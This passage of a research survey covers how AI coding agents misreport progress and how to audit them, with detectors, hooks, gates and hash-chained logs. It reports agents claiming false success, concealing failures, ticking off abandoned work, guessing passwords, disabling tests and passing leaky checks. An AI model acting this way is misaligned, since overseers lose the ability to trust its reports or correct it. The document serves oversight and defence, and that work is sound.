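| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Citing the health of an old version as proof that a new fix is running |

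The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category. They cover only problems that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users probably notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than of those counted here.

In one of the misreported observations, the agent created four new to-do files and reported that pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the folder contained 10. After the user asked about the jump, the agent recounted and corrected the project's status file. An auditor could have caught the error by counting the files. The agent misreported its own additions but didn't misstate the old plan or any finished item, so this wasn't retroactive rewriting. The error also made the work look less complete than it was, which is hard to explain as an attempt to impress the user.

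To estimate how common false claims are, the researchers took one report from each session in a separate random sample. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. One author labelled the claims and another verified the labels. The researchers caution that these figures describe their sample and aren't an estimate for the whole collection. The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to record and publish their sessions, and sessions whose results they abandoned may be missing.

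The earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, in code editors and on the command line. It counted a problem when a developer visibly pushed back, and found seven recurring forms of misalignment, including misreading the project, breaking the user's rules and misreporting progress. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 22.58% of these episodes.

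Tang and colleagues also found that the overall rate of misalignment fell over time while the share due to inaccurate self-reporting grew. This doesn't show that false reports became more common. Suppose 1,000 sessions once produced 100 problems, 20 of them false reports, and now produce 50 problems, 15 of them false reports. The share has risen from 20% to 30%, but the number of false reports has fallen from 20 to 15.

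Pushback is also an incomplete measure because developers don't object to false reports they believe, so the study can't count those reports.

### Why the figures differ

These percentages have different denominators, and the studies put agents in very different situations.

| Study | Figure | Counted out of | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% misleading | Runs that skipped a file | Long reviews designed to be demanding |
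| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% with an unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | Real coding sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% inaccurate self-reporting | Problems that developers objected to | Real coding sessions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0% to 24.84% deceptive, by model | Runs with a clear verdict | Simulated app tasks with added pressure or faults |

The rate of false success claims can depend heavily on the denominator, even within one experiment. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that operates desktop software on 361 tasks. The agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success on 64 of them, or 90%. It also claimed success on 267 tasks that it did complete, so only 19% of its 331 success claims were false. The 19% figure is the relevant one for a reader who has only the agent's claim and doesn't yet know whether the run failed.

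A report counts towards the 37.24% if any of its claims is unfaithful, so a long report has more chances to be counted than a short one.

These studies assess what agents say in reports, and none measures how often agents tick off unfinished items on their own task lists. An agent can keep an accurate list and still give a false explanation of a bug in its report.

Zhang and colleagues describe one case of an agent ticking off an unfinished item, although the item was on the user's list, not the agent's own. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to change a Spotify playlist. The agent added songs but gave up on removing others after a notice threatened its future eligibility for such work. It then marked the task complete in the to-do app Todoist and reported the additions without mentioning the removals. Even if every tick were this easy to interpret, a single case would not show how often agents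 tick off unfinished items.

### What detectors can add

Checking every claim by hand takes a long time, so several teams have built automatic detectors. The task is hard for language models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that on TRAIL, the set of agent logs in which experts had marked errors, the best long-context model scored only 11%. Detectors that look specifically for false reports do better. (The adherence judges ask a different question, whether the agent followed its plan.)

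Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into checkable claims, compares each one with the log up to that point, and returns a judgment with supporting evidence. The four categories of false claim guide its search. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Result on 2,356 claims | FaithDetector | Baseline |
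|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.24% | 4.17% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. For example, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this false claim, which the baseline missed.

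In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim that installing a project's packages had created the file package-lock.json, because nothing later in the log confirmed that the file was there. The researchers accepted the claim because the log showed that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded, and the command normally creates this file. In an audit, if the files survive, the auditor can easily check this sort of alarm by looking for the file. Otherwise, the auditor has to decide how much to infer from a tool's normal behaviour.

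The auditor that Zhang and colleagues built for AgentDecept works in two stages. A language model first extracts the agent's claims, the tool results and any disclosures, with exact quotations and their turns in the log. A program rejects quotations that don't appear in the source. A separate call to the model then decides from this evidence whether the report was misleading and in what way:

- falsification, an explicit false claim
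- concealment, leaving out an important fact that the agent already knew
- equivocation, evasive wording about a known problem

Putting the evidence in time order is particularly useful for checking ticks. Suppose an agent ticks an item after one test passes, and a broader test fails two turns later. The agent didn't know about the failure when it ticked the item, but it is concealing the failure if it then leaves the tick in place and reports that everything works. An auditor who compared the tick only with the latest test result might wrongly conclude that the agent already knew about the failure when it ticked the item.

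The rates in the earlier table, from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, come from the auditor's verdicts. The researchers combined three judgments for each run and flagged doubtful cases for human review, but a flag doesn't mean that a person has reviewed the case. The rates therefore don't show how accurate the auditor is.

Xu and colleagues built MCAIR, a system that uses the model's internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. MCAIR combines the representations from the first step of a run, the last few steps and the final report, and a simple statistical model turns them into a risk score. On three small open-weight models, MCAIR had an F1 of 0.79 to 0.80. The best language-model judges reached 0.70 to 0.77, but they were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, so a newer judge might narrow the gap.

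Unlike FaithDetector and the AgentDecept auditor, MCAIR can give a warning before the agent writes its report. When the risk was high, the researchers had the agent review its evidence and correct itself. In tests on two of the models, this cut the rate of unfaithful reports by an average of 41 percentage points.

The experiment may overstate how well MCAIR works, however. All the unfaithful runs came from tasks that couldn't succeed, such as those with an unreadable file, while every run on a working task counted as faithful. A detector could therefore score fairly well just by recognising a broken environment. The researchers partly guarded against this by including honest reports of failure on the same impossible tasks. MCAIR also needs access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial agents don't have.

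Zhang and colleagues tried to get around the access problem by replaying logs through an open-weight model and reading that model's representations. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of ordinary turns, their detector caught 56.8% of 37 runs that contained explicit false claims. But runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, and if false alarms on different turns were independent, an honest run of that length would have about a 28% chance (1 − 0.98^16) of triggering at least one.

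CURA, the monitor described in Kumar and colleagues' paper, checks the agent's behaviour for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions, unexpected screens and phrases like "going in circles". At one setting, it caught 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful ones. Its alarms can prompt someone to check a run while there is still time to step in, but they can't identify which completion claim is false.

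### When false claims are rare

FaithDetector's precision of about 91% depends on how common false claims were in its test. Its scores imply that about 20% of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. If false ticks are rarer in an audit, a larger share of the detector's flags will be wrong, even if it works just as well.

Let *b* be the share of claims that are false, *r* the share of false claims that the detector catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

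precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 items marked complete, and 200 of them (2%) were not really done. FaithDetector, with a recall of 86.98% and a false-alarm rate of 2.24%, would catch about 174 of those 200 and wrongly flag about 220 of the other 9,800. Only about 44% of its 394 flags would be correct.

| Share of claims that are false | Share of flags that are right |
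|---|---|
| 20% | 91% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 2% | 44% |
| 1% | 28% |

The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate of false ticks. The calculation also assumes that the detector's error rates carry over from reports to task lists, which they may not. In a report, an agent often states what it did and how, but a task-list item such as "add tests" gives a detector much less to compare with the log. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some errors with the detector, in which case its true error rates would be higher than the measured ones.

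When 2% of ticks are false, an auditor who treated every flag as proof would therefore accuse the agent wrongly more often than not. But the flags would still be a good way to choose which ticks to check by hand. Checking the 394 flagged ticks would uncover 174 false ones, while checking 394 at random would uncover about 8.

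## Keeping plans so that changes can be checked

An auditor often has to answer "cannot tell" because nobody kept the record needed to settle the question. Whoever runs the agent can prevent many of these gaps by deciding before the run what the harness will save. Better records make it much easier to find where an agent rewrote its plan, though they don't stop it from doing so.

### What to keep, and what it costs

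| Choice | What an auditor gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Save every version of the plan | The original wording and the order of the changes | A longer history to read |
| Give each item a permanent ID | A reworded item no longer looks like a deletion and an addition | The agent has to use the right ID |
| Require a reason that points to an observation | A specific claim to check against the log | Extra text, and a temptation to invent reasons |
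| Offer "cancelled", "deferred" and "blocked" as statuses | Unfinished work stays visible without a false tick | Some agents may give up too early |
| Keep a fixed copy of the request | A standard that the agent can't shorten | Someone has to add the user's later messages |
| Link each completion to evidence | No search for the relevant test | The agent has to produce the evidence |
| Store the history where the agent can't edit it | Old versions that the agent can't alter | Separate storage and permissions |

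Saving every version of the plan and keeping a copy of the request are the easiest measures, because the harness can do both without involving the model. They would have been enough to reveal the rewrite in run B, where the agent replaced "run full suite" with "run account tests" after finishing the work.

The three extra statuses need fixed meanings, because an agent can hide difficult work almost as well by marking it as cancelled as by deleting it. "Cancelled" should mean that nobody needs the item any more, "deferred" that someone still has to do it later, and "blocked" that the agent can't do it without outside help.

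The harness should write each record when the change happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guidance for audit trails also warns against reconstructing records after the work is complete. A history that the agent wrote at the end of run B would probably have contained the same false account as its final report.

### A minimal record

The constructed entry below records a justified change in run A, where the full test suite couldn't start. The agent marks the item as blocked instead of rewording it, and would add "run account tests" as a new item in the next entry. R2 is the user's requirement that the full suite pass.

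```
{
  "seq": 57,
  "time": "2026-10-07T10:42:08Z",
  "item": "T6",
  "before": {"text": "Run full suite", "status": "in_progress"},
  "after": {"text": "Run full suite", "status": "blocked"},
  "reason": "The suite can't start: payment server unreachable",
  "observation": 56,
  "request": "R2",
  "effect": "R2 not met until the full suite passes",
  "approved_by": null,
  "evidence": null
}
```

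The number 56 refers to the event in the log where the harness recorded the error. Actions and plan changes have to share one sequence of numbers, or the auditor can't tell which came first.

| Field | Who fills it in | Which of the five tests it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| seq, time | Harness | Whether an observation came before the edit, and whether the edit came before the action |
| item, before | Harness, from its saved copy | Whether the old version is visible |
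| after | Agent | Whether the list still covers the request, and what the agent claims to have completed |
| reason | Agent | Whether the reason is visible |
| observation | Agent | Whether a relevant observation came first |
| request, effect | Agent, using the harness's list of requirements | Whether the plan covers the request or states the gap |
| approved_by | Harness, from the user's reply | Whether the user agreed to a narrower request |
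| evidence | Agent, as a reference to a logged result | Whether a completion claim is true |

It is safer for the harness to fill in the "before" text, because the agent could misstate the old plan. The harness can also reject an observation number that doesn't exist or is later than the edit, but it can't easily check whether the observation is relevant, so a reader still has to judge that.

### OpenAI's ExecPlans

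OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* explains how to keep much of this information in an ordinary text file called an ExecPlan. A newcomer with only this file and the project's current code should be able to carry on the work. OpenAI says that a very similar document enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt, but gives no figures on how accurate the resulting plans were.

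Every ExecPlan must have four sections that the agent keeps up to date:

| Section | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Progress | A checklist with timestamps, updated at every stopping point, with half-finished tasks split into what is done and what remains |
| Surprises & Discoveries | Unexpected findings, each with a short piece of evidence such as test output |
| Decision Log | Each decision, with its rationale, date and author |
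| Outcomes & Retrospective | What the agent achieved and what remains, compared with the original purpose |

When the agent revises the plan, it must update every affected section and add a note at the bottom describing the change and the reason for it. If it changes course partway through the work, it must also explain why in the Decision Log and update Progress. In run A, the date error would go under Surprises & Discoveries and the switch to a bulk import in the Decision Log. A reader could then follow the change without opening the harness's log.

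The instructions also help people check claims that work is complete. They call for results that a person can observe, such as a web address that returns "OK", and suggest adding a test that fails before the change and passes after it. Such a test is better evidence than one that might have passed even before the change.

However, the agent writes the whole file and can edit any of it. It could misstate several things:

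- The times. An agent could finish a bulk import, then add a Decision Log entry dated an hour earlier.
- The old plan. Updating every section tends to remove the earlier wording, which leaves the agent's own description of the change.
- The purpose. If the agent narrows the stated purpose from "pass the full suite" to "pass the account tests", the final comparison will look fine.
- The evidence. The agent chooses which lines of output to paste.

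The Progress section has only ticked and unticked boxes, so the agent has to explain in words that a step is blocked or cancelled. The agent also has instructions to resolve ambiguities itself and continue to the next milestone without asking the user. This suits a seven-hour unattended run, but the user has no chance to object before the agent narrows the request.

A harness could fix most of these weaknesses by saving a copy of the file after each edit, along with the user's original messages. The instructions tell the agent to commit its work frequently, so version control may already hold older copies if the commits include the plan. But the agent makes those commits and may have permission to rewrite them. Sending them to a server that blocks changes to earlier commits is safer.

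### A test that must pass

A harness can also check a completion claim before accepting it. In Claude Code, developers can do this with hooks, which are commands or other checks that run at fixed points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a TaskCompleted hook, which runs when an agent tries to mark an item as completed. The sample script runs the project's tests. If they fail, it exits with code 2, which keeps the item open and sends the agent the script's error message.

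A Stop hook runs when the agent finishes responding and can send it back to work. To prevent endless loops, Claude Code ends the turn after the hook has sent the agent back eight times in a row without a tool call in between. Stop hooks also don't run when the user interrupts the agent. A turn can therefore end without the check passing, so the hook should write its result to the log for auditors.

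Such a check is worth requiring because an agent's own report of success can be weak evidence. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, reports that agents declared 52% of failed steps complete without naming a failing check or a missing requirement. They made the same kind of clean report for 73% of the steps that passed, so a clean report was only about 1.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure.

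A passing test can also be weak evidence. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a page-layout engine that passed every public test but gave floats (boxes that other content flows around) the wrong size. Only 2 of the public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents extend a feature in stages, 273 runs passed the tests for the last stage, so a hook that ran only those tests would have accepted them all. But 69 of those runs (25%) failed the tests for the complete feature.

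*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines how completion checks go wrong. The harness it describes accepts a step as done only after the step passes a gate, which is a check that the agent can't edit. But some gates pass when the work they should check is missing, so an agent could satisfy them by deleting its work. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 such gates in their own collection, all of which had passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations in a fixed set of formats, so it never examined an invented one in any other format.

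After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 deliberately broken pieces of work in the original test set. When the researchers broke the work in new ways, the gates wrongly accepted 23.3% of it, so the result on the original set mostly showed that the researchers had fixed the faults they already knew about. These rates come from one independent team's gates and don't show how often other gates fail. Anyone can copy the method, though, by deliberately breaking some finished work and checking whether the gate rejects it.

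Retries make a leaky gate worse. Suppose it wrongly accepts any given piece of bad work with probability α, and an agent submits *n* different bad attempts. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^*n*.

With α = 5% and eight attempts, that is about 34%.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the gate. Claude Code can read hooks from a settings file inside the project, which an agent with write access might change. Administrators can instead define hooks in managed settings, where user or project settings can't turn them off.

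### A separate evaluator

Some requirements are hard to write as tests, so a developer may want another model to judge them. Asking the same agent to check again isn't very reliable. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked an agent to recheck a task item by item. The agent reported that all 10 items were complete and that the feature worked, but when the developer tried it, they got an error because the database lacked a column.

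With Claude Code's /goal command, the user writes a condition, and a separate small, fast model checks it against the conversation after each turn. According to Anthropic, this model judges the condition met, not yet met, or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, the agent continues with the model's reason as guidance. If the model judges it impossible, Claude Code ends the goal and records a failure with the reason, so the agent doesn't have to claim success to stop.

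The evaluator doesn't run commands or read files, so it can judge only what the agent has put in the conversation, and faked test output may well pass. Anthropic recommends a condition that names a measurable result, the command that should prove it, and anything that mustn't change, such as other test files.

Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify* suggests having a fresh model try to refute the result, and asking agents for evidence such as test output instead of a claim of success. Checking evidence is usually faster than repeating the work.

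The safest way to use a model is alongside a fixed test, accepting work only if it passes both. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a model this way can't increase the number of false acceptances, however bad the model is, because work must still pass the fixed test. The model can only reject more work, some of it wrongly. This guarantee no longer holds if the model can overrule the test.

### Human approval for a narrower request

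Neither a test nor an evaluator may change what the user asked for. The harness should ask the user before the agent drops a requirement.

In Claude Code, a developer could do this with a PreToolUse hook, which runs before a tool call and can return "ask" to show the user a permission prompt. The hook could check for calls that delete a task and include the affected requirement in the prompt. In an unattended run, Claude Code can deny the call and give the agent the reason. The task then stays on the list, which is usually the right outcome.

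A simple hook catches deletions more reliably than rewordings. The harness can reduce this problem by asking for approval when an agent rewords, cancels or deletes an item that has a requirement number. It shouldn't ask about every edit, because a user who sees forty prompts an hour is likely to start approving them without reading.

Claude Code also provides the text of the plan that the user approved, in the result of the tool call that ends planning mode. Anthropic recommends that hooks use this text instead of rereading the plan file. A hook could save it at that point as the baseline for later changes.

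### A way to stop without claiming success

Some tasks can't be finished without outside help, and a check that accepts only success leaves the agent no valid way to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested how agents behave in this position. They introduced faults, such as a read-only source folder, into 102 software repair tasks, then ran eight models with a limit of 80 steps.

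In one comparison on faults that needed outside help, agents used up all their steps in 34.0% of runs. This fell to 6.7% when researchers added a tool called escalate_to_human, which ends the run and files a report for a person, and told the agents when to use it. In some runs, agents tried something unsafe, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, after they had enough evidence that they were stuck. The share of these runs also fell, from 3.89% to 0.68%.

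Before the researchers added the tool, the agents could already end a run honestly by submitting their work with a "verified" field set to false. So the improvement probably came from a clearly described way to ask for help, not just from an extra field value. A "blocked" status may likewise do little unless the instructions explain when to use it. The study didn't measure task lists, so it can't show how many false ticks such a status would prevent.

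The tool had little effect on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. For that model, the researchers added a monitor that prompted it to review the remaining work once the log showed it was stuck. When they later repaired the environment, the model completed 21.8% of the tasks with the monitor and 7.6% without it.

Almost all the reports named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified. A blocked item should therefore have a field for each.

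### Append-only and hash-chained logs

An append-only log isn't supposed to allow changes to old entries, and a hash chain makes it possible to detect any that happen anyway. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log built this way:

1. The system writes each event in a standard format, so that the same content always produces the same text.
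2. It joins that text to the event's sequence number and the previous entry's hash, and computes a new hash from all three.
3. It stores the event together with both hashes.
4. To check the log, a program repeats the calculation from the first entry and reports the first one that doesn't match.
5. The operator regularly copies the latest hash to a separate place that nobody can overwrite.

In symbols, the hash of entry *i* is

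*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ eventᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces together.

Suppose someone changes the item "run full suite" in entry 1 to "run account tests". The entry's hash no longer matches its text. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 2, so they would also have to update entry 2 and every entry after it. Someone with full control of the log could do this, so the operator needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

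In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a similar chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last event, whose hash no later entry contained. Adding a separate hash for each batch of 100 events closed this gap. Neither method could expose two complete but conflicting versions of the log until the researchers published the hashes of one version.

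The full system used 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds to record each event, compared with 272 bytes and about 20 microseconds for a plain log. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports a much larger slowdown, 93 times, because it compared its chain with adding items to a list in memory. The chain could still record about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. Neither system would noticeably slow an agent that makes a few tool calls per minute.

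Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a team checking its own agents. Publishing hashes on a public blockchain makes sense mainly when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to trust.

A valid chain shows that an entry hasn't changed since the harness wrote it. It doesn't show that the entry was true, because the calculation works equally well on any text. But if an agent writes a false report, it can't later deny having written it or replace it with an admission.

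The log may also be incomplete. Actions an agent takes outside the harness never enter the chain, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't claim to detect them. Their recorder also leaves out the model's reasoning by design, so any reason for changing the plan would have to be in the plan update itself. Someone who takes over the computer that writes the log can also add false entries with valid hashes from then on.

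### Objections

One objection is that all this costs tokens and time. The required fields do add some text, but the harness can fill in the times, old versions and IDs without using the model. If the agent writes 40 extra tokens for each of 20 changes, that comes to 800 tokens, which is very little for a run that lasts an hour. (These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody seems to have measured the cost of such records.)

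Cutting text doesn't always save money. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that reducing a task description to just the user story raised the cost of coding runs by 29.7%, with an uncertainty interval of 5.1% to 58.7%. The study covered only five tasks and tested users' instructions, not agents' plans, so it is at most a reason not to assume that shorter text is cheaper.

Running the checks will probably take longer than writing the records. If a test suite takes twenty minutes, running it for each of ten items adds more than three hours. A developer could run quick tests for each item and the full suite once before the agent stops. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises including the cost of verification in a system's accounts when it limits how often a check can run.

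A more serious objection is that an agent required to give a reason could easily invent one, particularly when it has simply changed its mind. The form should therefore accept "no new observation" as an answer, and the harness shouldn't reject edits that give it. An invented reason that cites a specific event is easier to expose than one that mentions "unexpected issues", though an agent may still fool a hurried auditor by citing a real but unrelated error.

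Requiring explanations could also discourage agents from making needed changes to their plans. An agent might keep working on a bad approach to avoid writing an explanation, or change the plan without recording it. Developers could reasonably require a full entry only when a change affects the request or a plan that the user approved, and let the agent reorder steps or add a test without one. ExecPlans treat revision as part of the work, which may help. Whether such records make agents replan less is still an open question. Developers could test this by giving agents tasks with a deliberately bad first plan, with and without the required fields.

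Newer models often work without a task list, so there may be no items to attach these records to. Anthropic still lets developers turn the list on, and auditing is a good reason to. Developers who leave it off should check any TaskCompleted hooks, which normally run when the agent updates a task. After a switch to a model without the task tools, these hooks may never run and never report a problem. Stop hooks and /goal don't depend on the list.

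If the agent keeps no list, the harness can attach records to the numbered requirements in the request. The agent then needs to write a record only when it departs from a requirement, and it accounts for every requirement at the end. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.1 includes a sample prompt with a similar final checklist, which marks each planned item as "Done" or "Closed" and gives a reason for anything closed. For an audit, the checklist should list the user's requirements instead of the agent's planned items.
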